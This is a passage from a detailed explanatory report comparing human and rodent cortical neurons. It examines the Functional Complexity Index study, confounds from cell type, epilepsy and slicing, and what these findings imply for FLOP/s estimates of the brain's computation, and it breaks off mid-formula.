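A neuron that fires once per second has about 1,000 silent milliseconds for every spike. At that rate, the values in the third row mean that the network ranks an average of about seven silent milliseconds above each spike of the human neuron and about two above each spike of the rat neuron. The network is accurate for both cells, but its error is three times larger for the human one.

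A network can have an AUC close to 1 without predicting almost every spike correctly. Because spikes are so rare, wrong predictions for only a few milliseconds per second can still cause misses and false alarms. In the researchers' example recording, the network missed some of the human neuron's spikes.

Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the error adds 0.15 to the score, whatever the starting error. The ratio between two scores doesn't show how many times as complex one neuron is as another, because the zero point is arbitrary. The average scores were 0.380 for human neurons and 0.224 for rat neurons, a ratio of 1.7. If the researchers had set the zero point at an AUC of 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the same accuracies would have given scores of 0.59 and 0.48, a ratio of 1.2.

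### Scores by species and layer

The researchers released their trained networks on Hugging Face, a website for sharing such models. Their release, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists the published score of every cell, and the species averages match those in the preprint. Converted back to AUC, the averages are about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons, so the network's error is about twice as large for a typical human cell as for a typical rat cell. In the example pair, it was three times as large.

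| Average FCI | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3 | 0.422 | 0.210 |
| Layer 4 | 0.378 | 0.228 |
| Layer 5 | 0.374 | 0.245 |
| Layer 6 | 0.347 | 0.214 |
| All cells | 0.380 | 0.224 |

The lowest human score (0.315) is higher than the highest rat score (0.251). The difference between the averages is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹), but the test only accounts for variation between the modeled cells. It does not account for possible errors in the synapse settings, which all 12 human models share, so a mistake there would make all 12 scores wrong.

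In rats, layer 5 neurons scored significantly higher than layer 2/3 neurons (p = 0.048). In humans, layer 2/3 neurons scored highest, significantly above those in layers 4 and 5 (p = 0.013 and 0.010). The researchers connect this to the expansion of layer 2/3 in the human cortex. The pattern is tentative because there were only three cells per layer. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports that human layer 2/3 neurons scored significantly higher than those of the other layers. But the same kind of test on the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the comparison with layer 6, which has the lowest average score but varies widely.

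The human synapse settings also came from layers 2 and 3 only. Using them in deeper layers assumes that all human pyramidal neurons have similar synapses, which could hide or create differences between layers.

Training the network again on the same cell could change the cell's score by as much as 0.064, nearly twice the difference between layers 2/3 and 5 in rats. The researchers used the lowest score from three training runs, which is reasonable because the best imitation sets an upper limit on how hard a cell is to imitate. Averaging the three runs instead would increase the layer difference in rats from 0.036 to 0.053, so using the lowest score did not create that difference.

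### Dendritic area and the number of inputs

Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features of each neuron's shape to find out which were associated with a high FCI. The best single predictor was the total surface area of the dendrites, which statistically accounted for 74% of the variation in FCI (R² = 0.74). The total length of the branches that begin and end at forks accounted for 45%, and the number of such branches for 29%.

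Adding a second feature, the length of the longest branch between two forks, raised R² to 0.81, and the best combination of four features reached 0.88. For a tree of a given size, the FCI tended to be higher when more of the length lay between forks and less in the first and last segments. The researchers suggest that such a tree may have regions that work more independently of each other, but the FCI does not measure independence.

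The result for area is plausible, but the finer results are uncertain because the researchers searched 58 features in only 24 cells. With so many features and so few cells, some features will usually fit well by chance. The preprint also reports that 23 features together explain the scores completely, but almost any 23 features would, since a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit 24 numbers exactly.

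Dendritic size also determines how many inputs each model receives. At one excitatory synapse per micrometer of dendrite, a human layer 2/3 neuron of average dendritic length would have about 11,600 synapses and a mouse neuron about 5,500. Real synapses are farther apart in humans, so the models probably exaggerate how many more inputs human neurons receive.

A neuron with more inputs may be harder to imitate even if it combines them in the same way, because the network has to handle more signals with the same amount of training data. Dendritic length, which determines the number of synapses in these models, was one of the 58 features and predicted the scores less well than area. This suggests that the number of inputs is not the whole explanation, although length and area are too closely related to separate their effects with 24 cells. A better test would use the synapse density measured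 in each species.

### Exchanging the synapses

To separate the effect of shape from that of synapses, the researchers gave all 24 cells rat synapses and trained the networks again. Human neurons still scored higher, but the gap was much smaller (p = 0.022). The average human score fell from 0.38 to about 0.26, while the rat average stayed at 0.22. The network's error was about 20% larger for human cells than for rat cells, down from twice as large.

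About three-quarters of the original gap in FCI therefore disappears with the human synapse settings. The human cells still had more inputs in this test, so the number of inputs and the shape of the tree together account for only the remaining quarter. This division is approximate, because human synapses might add more complexity to a large tree than to a small one.

The researchers then looked for the synaptic property responsible. In the models, human and rat synapses differ in the strength of their AMPA and NMDA currents, and in γ, the steepness of the NMDA receptors' response to voltage. The researchers tested two hybrids. They also activated increasing numbers of synapses on one oblique branch of a human layer 2/3 model to see whether this produced an NMDA spike.

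| Synapse type | Strength and other settings | γ | NMDA spike with up to 50 synapses | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Rat | Rat | No | Lowest |
| Hybrid A | Rat | Human | No | Slightly higher |
| Hybrid B | Human | Rat | Yes | Slightly higher |
| Human | Human | Human | Yes, from about 35 | Much higher |

Human synapses also raised the scores of rat cells, so their effect does not require a human dendrite. Aizenbud and colleagues concluded that the stronger nonlinearity of human NMDA receptors is the main synaptic cause, although the high scores required both strong synapses and the human γ. Hybrid B could produce NMDA spikes but scored only slightly above rat synapses, so being able to produce them was not enough for a high score.

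The main result is therefore sensitive to γ, and better measurements of γ could change it without any new information about dendrites. The evidence that γ differs between species is weak, since the human value from Eyal and colleagues lies within the rodent range. If γ is the same in both species and only synaptic strength differs, most of the gap disappears if the rat value is right, because human neurons should then have hybrid B synapses, but remains if the human value is right, because rat neurons should then have hybrid A synapses.

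The evidence that human synapses are stronger is better, because it includes recordings from connected pairs of neurons. But the NMDA conductance in the models comes from only three human cells. Aizenbud and colleagues cite a study by Testa-Silva and colleagues that found fewer NMDA spikes in human cells than in mouse cells, but they do not test settings based on it.

The FCI models also combine values from sources that disagree. Eyal and colleagues estimated synaptic strength using a membrane capacitance of about 0.5 µF/cm², but the FCI models use 1 µF/cm², so the human synapses may be too weak for the modeled cells. Correcting this might raise the human scores, so not every doubtful assumption favors the human neurons.

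### Missing channels and random input

The models have sodium and potassium channels only in the soma and axon, and in both species these channels behave like those in a model of a rat layer 5 neuron. The dendrites have no voltage-dependent channels apart from NMDA receptors, so they cannot produce sodium spikes or dendritic calcium action potentials (dCaAPs). The high human scores are therefore not evidence for the exclusive-or function, and they do not depend on dCaAPs being real or uniquely human.

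Aizenbud and colleagues reply that models of active dendrites that match experimental data are still rare. They propose adding sodium and calcium channels in future work. The effect on the comparison is hard to predict, because dCaAPs could make human layer 2/3 neurons harder to imitate and calcium spikes could do the same for rat layer 5 neurons. As long as NMDA receptors are the main source of nonlinearity in the dendrites, their settings will strongly affect the score.

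The input is also artificial, because the synapses fire at random and the clusters of active neighbors that trigger NMDA spikes arise only by chance. In a living brain, related inputs might cluster on the same branch or be scattered. The FCI therefore measures how hard it is to predict a neuron's response to random input, and two neurons could rank differently if their input had more structure.

The researchers acknowledge that fixing the output at one spike per second is a further limitation. A cell with more or stronger synapses needs a different mix of excitation and inhibition to reach that rate, so the human and rat models ran under different conditions. Comparing them at several firing rates would show how much this matters.

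### Networks of other sizes

Aizenbud and colleagues also acknowledge that the score depends on the network. A network with too much capacity could imitate every neuron well and hide real differences between them. In the preprint, they warn that a network with too little capacity could exaggerate those differences. According to Dolan, however, the published version says that networks with too few or too many layers both make the differences between cells look smaller, and that three layers is a middle ground.

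To check the effect of depth, the researchers also trained networks with two and seven layers on some of the cells. They report in the preprint that the neurons' ranking stayed almost the same, but do not show the results. For the published version, they trained networks with one, two, three and seven layers on all 24 cells. Shapira and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with the study, show the effect of depth for one human and one rat layer 2/3 neuron. Deeper networks were more accurate for both neurons, but less accurate for the human neuron than for the rat neuron at every depth.

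The idea of using accuracy this way predates the FCI and grew out of a 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained networks to imitate a rat layer 5 neuron. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) also treated lower accuracy as a sign of greater complexity. It compared versions of a simulated layer 5 neuron that received input on all or only part of the dendritic tree, again using networks 128 units wide and one, two, three or seven layers deep.

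These checks make it unlikely that the choice of three layers created the species difference, but they do not establish its size. A twofold difference in error could be larger or smaller with another network, even if the ranking stayed the same. The checks also used only one general type of network, and different neurons might be hard to imitate with another type.

On the Hugging Face page, 27 of the 72 three-layer networks were most accurate at about 500,000 training steps, the latest point listed, which suggests that many were still improving. Of these 27, 14 were trained on human cells and 13 on rat cells, so stopping early probably did not favor either species. The researchers also chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test data, which makes all the accuracies slightly too high. They did this for both species, so it is also unlikely to explain the gap.

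### Is one neuron equivalent to a deep network?

The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, states that a human cortical neuron has "computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network". As an example of the information processing involved, it describes distinguishing cats from dogs in images. The study did not measure this. Its neurons received random input and did not learn to classify anything. The researchers compared the neurons by the errors a network made when imitating each one, using the same network depth for every cell.

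Aizenbud and colleagues infer that a neuron with a higher FCI will typically need a deeper network to imitate it. This is reasonable, because deeper networks were more accurate for both cells in the example of Shapira and colleagues. But the FCI does not give the number of layers a network needs to be equivalent to a neuron. That number would depend on how much error is allowed, and a wider network might do as well as a deeper one.

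Even if a network imitates a neuron exactly, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can be trained to do. Engineers can train a network with three layers of 128 units to perform many different tasks, but a neuron can compute only the functions its dendrites and synapses allow. A neuron's response can also be hard to predict without being useful to the brain. Showing a computational advantage would require training models of human and rat neurons on the same tasks and comparing how many each could learn.

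Press coverage also went beyond the evidence. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals", as the press release did, although the researchers modeled only human and rat neurons. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* attributed the result to how human dendrites divide up their processing. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, but most of the gap disappeared when they changed the synapses but not the dendrites.

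A direct test of the claim about depth would be to set a target, such as an AUC of 0.997, and find the smallest network that reaches it for each neuron. The researchers have released the accuracies of their networks at all four depths, so others could start on this comparison without training new networks.

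## Comparisons across species, cell types and patients

Most studies that compare human and rodent neurons use tissue from surgical patients, usually with epilepsy, and from healthy laboratory animals. Differences between the two groups could reflect a species difference, but also larger neurons, a different mix of cell types, disease, medication or tissue handling. Recordings from monkeys suggest that at least one feature thought to be uniquely human is common to primates. The low density of ion channels in human layer 5 neurons does look unusual among mammals, although this may be partly because researchers compared different cell types.

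### Channel density in ten mammals

The 2018 recordings from layer 5 did not show whether human neurons have unusually few channels for their size or all large neurons have sparse channels. In a 2021 paper, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and their colleagues compared layer 5 pyramidal neurons from ten species. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* lists them as Etruscan shrews, gerbils, mice, rats, guinea pigs, ferrets, rabbits, marmosets, macaques and humans. The researchers studied HCN channels and two types of voltage-gated potassium channel.

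In the nine nonhuman species, larger neurons had more of these channels per unit of membrane. This sounds wasteful, because the cell has to spend energy pumping back the ions that pass through them. But a given volume of cortex contains less membrane when its neurons are larger. The total conductance of the channels in that volume, a measure of how easily current passes through them, is

G = g × S

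where g is the conductance per unit of membrane area and S is the membrane area per unit of cortical volume. For cylindrical dendrites that fill a fixed share f of the tissue, S is 4f/d, with d their diameter. Doubling the diameter halves the membrane area, so g has to double to keep G constant. The researchers found that G was indeed about the same in all nine species.

Human neurons did not fit this rule. They had far fewer channels per unit of membrane than their size predicted, and so a much lower total per unit of cortical volume. In the 2018 recordings, human dendrites had about a third as much HCN current per patch as rat dendrites. The rule predicts a higher density in the larger human neurons than in rat neurons, so as a rough estimate, the human density should be less than a third of the prediction.

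Harnett and colleagues infer that human neurons escaped a constraint on the size of the cortex by becoming more energy-efficient. The energy saved on pumping ions could then support more complicated synaptic connections or more frequent firing. This hypothesis about energy is based on measurements of ion channels. Tore and colleagues report that the sodium and potassium currents of an action potential overlap more in human neurons than in mouse neurons. Extra sodium therefore enters the cell, so each action potential probably uses more energy, which might offset some of the saving.

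Marmosets and macaques both fit the rule, so being a primate does not explain the human result. But the study included no apes other than humans. Chimpanzee neurons might also have sparse channels, in which case the change would be older than the human species. MIT News reports that the researchers want to study closer relatives of humans for this reason.

Size is also hard to rule out completely, because channel density might stop rising in any sufficiently large neuron. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues noted in 2018 that humans have the thickest cortex of any mammal except manatees, so predicting a human value requires extrapolating the rule from smaller-brained species. The human neurons were also the only ones in the study that came from epilepsy patients. Testing neurons from an ape or another animal with very long apical dendrites would help to separate these explanations.

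### A primate feature in the upper layers

In layer 2/3, however, where HCN channels affect human neurons much more than mouse neurons, monkey neurons are more like human ones. Radaelli, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *HCN channels reveal conserved and divergent physiology in supragranular pyramidal neurons*, found strong effects of HCN channels in squirrel monkeys and two species of macaque. The gene for one part of the channel, HCN1, was also active throughout the upper-layer excitatory neurons of New World monkeys, Old World monkeys and great apes.

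In one type of layer 2/3 neuron, the effects were stronger in macaques than in humans. Radaelli and colleagues conclude that these membrane properties, and the sensitivity to slow brain rhythms that comes with them, have stayed roughly the same over at least 36 million years of primate evolution. Comparing humans with mice alone could easily have made them look like human specializations.

Together, the two studies suggest that human neurons may have weaker HCN effects than macaque neurons in both layer 5 and part of layer 2/3. This could be a real species difference or an effect of illness or treatment, since the living human tissue came from surgical patients.

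Most other findings about human dendrites have not been tested in this way in monkeys. Studies of the dCaAP, the higher threshold for NMDA spikes and the Functional Complexity Index compared human neurons with those of rats or mice. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that dendritic trees are larger in most large-brained species, while the electrical properties of pyramidal neurons are remarkably consistent across mammals. This is some reason for caution about calling the findings specifically human.

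### Two types of layer 5 neuron

Layer 5 contains two main types of pyramidal neuron. Extratelencephalic (ET) neurons send their axons out of the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, to targets such as the spinal cord. Intratelencephalic (IT) neurons keep their axons within the telencephalon. According to *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents*, rodent ET neurons tend to have a thick apical tuft and fire in bursts, while IT neurons have a slender tuft and fire at regular intervals.

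ET neurons make up as many as 30% of the excitatory neurons in layer 5 of the mouse but only about 5% in humans, according to the Allen Institute's *These rare human neurons generate electrical signals in two different cellular parts*. A researcher who picks layer 5 cells at random would therefore compare a mixed mouse sample with a human sample made up almost entirely of IT neurons.

In 2018, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues selected large cells in both species, which should favor ET neurons, but they did not check the type by gene expression. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that selecting for size makes an ET neuron k times as likely to enter the sample as an IT neuron. If ET neurons are a fraction p of the layer, their share of the sample is

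share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The table uses the mouse proportion for rodents.

| Preference for ET neurons (k) | ET share of rodent sample | ET share of human sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% |
| 10 | 81% | 34% |
| 50 | 96% | 72% |

Even if sampling favored ET neurons tenfold, a rodent sample would be mostly ET and a human sample mostly IT. The real preference is unknown and could differ between species.

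This kind of mismatch could produce several of the differences the 2018 study found. In rodents, IT neurons burst less than ET neurons and have less HCN current and a higher input resistance. The human sample differed from the rat sample in the same three ways.

### Matching cells by gene expression

In rodents, researchers can identify ET neurons with genetic labels or with tracers that travel back along the axon from its target. Neither method is feasible in human surgical tissue, so Kalmbach, Hodge and colleagues (2021) used Patch-seq in *Signature morpho-electric, transcriptomic, and dendritic properties of human layer 5 neocortical pyramidal neurons*. They recorded from each cell and then identified which genes were active in it, which let them match human neurons to the mouse type with the most similar gene activity.

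Many properties of ET neurons were the same in humans and rodents. Where the species differed, the difference was often smaller than the one between ET and IT neurons of the same species. Confusing the two types could therefore make the species seem more different than they are.

Kalmbach also patched the dendrites of human ET neurons and recorded clear dendritic spikes. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded dendritic spikes in human layer 5 too, though these were weaker than in rats, so the Allen Institute's article overstates the disagreement when it says other researchers had not found such spikes in living human neurons. A sample of mostly IT neurons might explain the weaker spikes. But the presence of spikes in human ET dendrites does not show that they affect the soma as strongly as in rodents.

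The evidence on human ET neurons is also limited, because the researchers studied only a few dozen of them, from the middle temporal gyrus. The Allen Institute's *Multimodal Analysis of Human Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* contains electrical measurements from 113 human layer 5 cells, but gene-expression data for only 25 and dendritic tracings for only 15. Most cells in this dataset are therefore classified by how closely their electrical behavior resembles that of identified cells.

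Some results from the 2018 study do not depend on cell type. The researchers compared each rat neuron with itself before and after decoupling its soma from its distal dendrite, so a mixture of cell types could not have caused the change. Steady voltages faded over the same distance in both species. Any human cell with a dendrite 2.5 times as long as a rat's will therefore lose more of a distant signal unless its membrane or channels compensate. The cell-type problem mainly weakens the claims about channel density, bursting and the strength of dendritic spikes. It would also weaken the ten-species result if the human cells in that study were mostly IT neurons.

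Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues offer one argument that they compared equivalent neurons in rats and humans. Rat layer 5 neurons are about the same size as human layer 2/3 neurons, but their input resistance and firing are more similar to those of human layer 5 neurons. This suggests that a neuron's layer affects its electrical behavior more than its size does. It does not establish which of the two layer 5 types the researchers recorded.

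### Several types in layer 2/3

*Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* describes several types of human layer 2/3 neuron that differ in gene expression, dendritic size and electrical properties. One type is clearly distinct, but the others overlap. A neuron's depth below the cortical surface is a poor substitute for knowing its type. In a dataset of more than 1,400 human layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons, described in the *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*, depth explained only a small part of the variation in electrical properties.

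Gidon and colleagues chose their layer 2/3 cells at random and did not identify them by gene expression. Differences in cell type might explain why some dendrites fired trains of dCaAPs and others only one, and why many dCaAPs had no effect on the soma. Patch-seq on neurons with dCaAPs would show whether all human layer 2/3 neurons can produce them, and whether rats have a matching type that earlier recordings missed.

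### Epilepsy and its drugs

Gidon and colleagues published each patient's age, diagnosis and recent medication, so readers can see how far the group differs from a healthy population. Of the 30 patients, 27 had epilepsy. In the 26 whose age at onset is known, it began 4 to 38 years before surgery. All 27 took antiepileptic drugs, and 19 took two or more.

At least 25 of the 27 patients took a drug that acts mainly on sodium channels, such as lamotrigine, lacosamide or oxcarbazepine. Slices spend hours in drug-free fluid, which should wash out much of the drug, but years of seizures and treatment could have changed which channels the neurons make. This matters because the study's main finding is a spike that does not need sodium channels.

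To check whether epilepsy causes dCaAPs, the researchers also recorded from tumor patients. They found dCaAPs in four cells from three patients, for whom the paper lists no antiepileptic drugs. Two had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and the third had a slow-growing developmental tumor. The researchers concluded that dCaAPs are not related to disease or confined to one brain region.

The four cells are good evidence that dCaAPs do not require long-term epilepsy or its drugs, but they are too few to show whether dCaAPs are equally common, large or sharply tuned in the two groups. Tumors can also disturb the cortex around them, so these patients are not a healthy control group. The claim about regions is even weaker. One patient's tissue came from the frontal lobe, but the other two had tumors on the inner side of the temporal lobe, and both published example recordings are from there.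 At most two of the four cells could have come from outside the temporal lobe.

Pyramidal neurons may vary more between cortical regions in primates than in rodents. Layer 3 pyramidal neurons from the primary visual cortex and the frontal cortex are nearly identical in mice but differ significantly in rhesus monkeys. A finding from the human temporal cortex might therefore not apply to the rest of the human cortex, even if the equivalent finding in mice would apply across the mouse cortex.

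A larger study of tumor patients suggests that epilepsy does not explain all the differences between human and rat neurons. *Phylogenetic divergence of GABAB receptor signaling in neocortical networks over adult life* (2025) compared neurons from 53 patients, aged 28 to 77, with those of rats at three ages between 1 and 14 months. Neurons from the 29 patients who had no seizures and had not taken levetiracetam, a common antiepileptic drug, still differed from rat neurons in basic excitability. These were general measurements of how cells respond to injected current, so they support a species difference in excitability but do not test any of the findings about dendrites.

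Epilepsy could still change the size of a species difference. Yoon found a higher threshold for NMDA spikes in tissue from epilepsy patients than from older tumor patients, so using only one of these groups would have given a different human value.

### Transport, slicing and anesthesia

Rat brains are usually sliced immediately, but human tissue must first be transported. To test whether this delay damages dendrites, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues kept one half of a rat's brain for 25 minutes in the cooler they used for human samples, then sliced it and recorded from its dendrites. These dendrites were as excitable as those from rat tissue sliced immediately.

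Both the patients and the rats were adults, and the researchers used the same slicing equipment, solutions, slice thickness and recovery time for both species. They also checked the effects of cut branches and of time since slicing. The check on time was important because they used some human slices for much longer than any rat slice. Together, these precautions make it unlikely that transport or slicing caused the large differences in input resistance.

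A sham transport does not reproduce what happens before surgeons remove the tissue. They usually removed the cortex within 90 minutes of the start of the procedure. The patients' anesthesia mostly combined propofol with an opioid, whereas the rats received isoflurane and died immediately afterward. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that disease, medication and anesthesia could all have affected how the dendrites combined their inputs. Researchers could test the effect of anesthesia by giving rats the same drugs for the same length of time before taking the tissue.

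### What a slice leaves out

Even a perfect slice from a healthy person would lack the constant synaptic input that makes a neuron's membrane leakier in the intact brain, and a fourfold increase in leakiness halves the length constant.

In the earlier exponential estimate for layer 5, 43% of a steady voltage at a distant site reached the soma in the rat, compared with 12% from the equivalent site in the human. Halving the length constant squares these fractions, giving about 19% and 1.4%, so the ratio between rat and human would rise from 3.6 to 13. The fourfold change is only an example, and the calculation assumes that background input affects the whole dendrite equally and has the same effect in both species. But it shows that a modest species difference measured in a quiet slice could be much larger in an active brain.

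Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine could give distant inputs more influence by closing potassium or HCN channels in a dendrite, so that less current leaks out. They alter ion channels across large areas of the brain, and their levels change with sleep, attention and arousal. Noradrenaline regulates the excitability of layer 5 dendrites in living rodents.

Anesthesia gives further evidence that the coupling between dendrite and soma depends on brain state. According to the Allen Institute, signals in the dendrites of ET neurons become disconnected from the rest of the cell in animals under general anesthesia. The weak coupling measured in human slices might therefore be partly a property of the slice, and human neurons might be more strongly coupled in an awake person.

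Recordings from dendrites in an awake monkey would address much of this, because they would come from a large primate neuron receiving natural input, without epilepsy or its drugs. In human tissue, experimenters can restore some of the missing conditions by adding neuromodulators to the fluid or by using a dynamic clamp, in which a computer continuously adjusts the injected current to imitate thousands of synapses opening. Repeating the paired soma and dendrite recordings under these conditions, in human and rodent cells of the same genetic type, would show whether the species difference shrinks or grows.

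## Consequences for estimates of the brain's computation

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain might change little even if a human neuron performs more computation than a rodent neuron. These estimates usually already rely on human synapse counts, and most of the brain's neurons are not cortical pyramidal cells. Correcting for human dendrites would probably raise the total less than tenfold, while existing estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

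### Where rodent neurons enter the estimates

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

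These conclusions are based mainly on a method that adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. The table shows the method's two main parts.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Firing decisions | 10¹¹ neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

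A firing decision is the step from a neuron's inputs to its output spikes. The low estimate assumes a simple threshold function, computed every 10 milliseconds. The high estimate assumes a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes a cell's ion channels but omits its dendrites.

Some of the evidence that such simple models are good enough comes from rodents, although neither model represents a rodent neuron. In several experiments, researchers injected fluctuating current into the soma and tested how well a simple model predicted the spikes. Carlsmith points out that current injected there bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

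Carlsmith says dendritic computation is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require. He warns that results from animals may not apply to humans, but does not give a separate estimate for human neurons in his discussion of dendrites.

One much higher estimate does start directly from a rodent neuron. Carlsmith took the network that Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate a rat layer 5 neuron, multiplied the FLOP/s needed to run it by 10¹¹ neurons, and got about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

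### Cost per synaptic event

The length of the dendrites doesn't affect an estimate that counts a fixed number of FLOPs for each spike arriving at a synapse. The number of synapses does, but the estimate already uses human counts. Using mouse counts instead would change the result little, because electron microscopy gives about 15,000 synapses per human pyramidal neuron and 12,000 per mouse neuron.

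Dendrites can still add to the cost if each subunit applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and 10 FLOPs for one nonlinear function, or 1,010 in all. Dividing the inputs among 10 subunits raises this to 1,120, because each subunit needs its own nonlinear function and one more addition at the soma. For N inputs and S subunits,

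cost = N + 11S + 10

A branching tree cannot have more subunits than inputs, so the number of FLOPs can rise by a factor of about 11 at most. With 15,000 inputs, the formula gives 15,164 FLOPs for 14 subunits, as in simulated rat neurons, and 15,285 for 25 subunits, as in simulated human neurons, an increase of less than 1%.

This calculation assumes that every input requires an addition at every time step. Most synapses are silent most of the time, and a program could skip them. At one spike per second each, 15,000 synapses deliver an average of 15 spikes per millisecond. If the program adds only those inputs but still evaluates every subunit each millisecond, it performs 179 FLOPs per millisecond with 14 subunits and 300 with 25, a ratio of 1.7.

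Carlsmith notes that computing 100 or 1,000 extra nonlinear functions per neuron at every time step could raise the FLOP/s needed by a similar factor. A human neuron with 25 subunits would need 300,000 FLOP/s, still below the high estimate of a million FLOP/s per neuron.

### Cost per simulated compartment

A detailed simulation updates every compartment of the dendrites at every time step, so the computation it needs grows roughly with dendritic length. For layer 2/3, the averages from Kanari and colleagues give a human-to-mouse length ratio of 2.1. The human-to-rat ratios in the hippocampus are smaller, at 1.7 for CA3 and 1.4 for CA1, based on lengths listed by Tore and colleagues.

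For example, dividing the layer 2/3 dendrites into 30 µm compartments gives about 390 compartments for the human neuron and 180 for the mouse neuron. If each compartment needs as many operations as a Hodgkin–Huxley model (1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond), simulating the human neuron takes about 4.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s and the mouse neuron about 2.2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

The ratio is more reliable than these totals. Carlsmith's very rough figure for a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron is 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the human figure here. The rat figure comes from comparing running times, which depend on hardware and software as well as on the number of operations. More types of ion channel and shorter time steps would increase the FLOP/s needed per compartment, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

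The ratio of 2.1 also applies only to estimates that multiply the computation of one neuron by the number of neurons. Someone who simulated a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex and scaled the result up to the volume of the human cortex might instead overestimate the computation. Adding up average dendritic lengths gives about 760 meters of dendrite per cubic millimeter in the mouse, compared with 300 in humans. If the two species have similar lengths per volume, as Kanari and colleagues concluded, the scaled-up estimate would need little correction.

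It is also unclear whether matching the brain requires compartments this small. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers still disagree about the right scale for describing dendritic computation, and their proposals range from whole dendritic regions to single spines. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, defines a brain emulation as a model that matches the brain's components and dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Longer dendrites increase the computation needed only if the chosen level of detail includes them.

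The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies experimental data as the bottleneck for emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms, so computing power may not be the main obstacle for now.

### Cost of a network that imitates the neuron

Earlier researchers had used small artificial networks to reproduce a simulated neuron's average firing rate, according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*. Beniaguev and colleagues set the harder target of predicting every spike to the millisecond. They gave their simulated neuron random synaptic input and trained a network with seven layers of 128 units to reproduce its output. The network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the soma. When they removed the voltage dependence of the NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

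Carlsmith calculated the cost of the seven-layer network from its structure. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over a 35-millisecond window, and the other six layers process its output:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

other layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is about 9.2 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports the same number of trainable parameters in the original code. The two counts should match because the network uses each weight once per simulated millisecond. At two FLOPs per weight, simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

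Most of this computation comes from reading the inputs rather than from the network's depth. A single layer of 128 units with the same inputs and window would still require 62% of it. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that accuracy was already close to its limit with four layers, and four layers of the same design would require 81% as much computation as seven. So if human neurons need deeper networks, the computation would not necessarily increase in proportion to the depth.

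The table shows how changes to the original network would affect how much computation it requires. The changes are hypothetical, since nobody has shown that modelling a human neuron requires any of them.

| Change to the seven-layer network | Cost compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times as many inputs | 1.7 |
| Twice as many layers | 1.4 |
| Twice as many units per layer | 2.8 |
| All three | 5.9 |

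The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) can't replace these guesses with a measured correction, because it measures error at a fixed network size. The networks released on Hugging Face are about 59 megabytes each, or roughly 15 million weights at four bytes per weight. The error was about twice as large for human neurons as for rat neurons, but that doesn't show how much larger a network would have to be to predict a human neuron as well as a rat neuron.

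To convert the difference in error into a difference in size, we need to know how fast the error falls as the network grows. Suppose the error is proportional to size⁻ᵃ, with the same value of a for both species. Halving the error then requires a network 2^(1/a) times as large, which is twice the size if a is 1, four times if a is 0.5, ten times if a is 0.3 and about 1,000 times if a is 0.1. We can't determine a from the published scores for three-layer networks, and the formula would not hold if the error levels off.

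The depth comparison by Shapira and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because every network had 128 units per layer. A wider network or a longer time window might close the gap even if extra layers alone never do. Even the network of this type that needs the fewest operations would give only an upper limit, because a different kind of model might need fewer.

### Exclusive-or at little extra cost

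The claim that a human dendrite can compute exclusive-or (XOR) sounds important for these estimates because a standard threshold unit cannot. But a function can be impossible for one type of unit and still take very few operations to compute. Let x be the sum of two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The function

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1)

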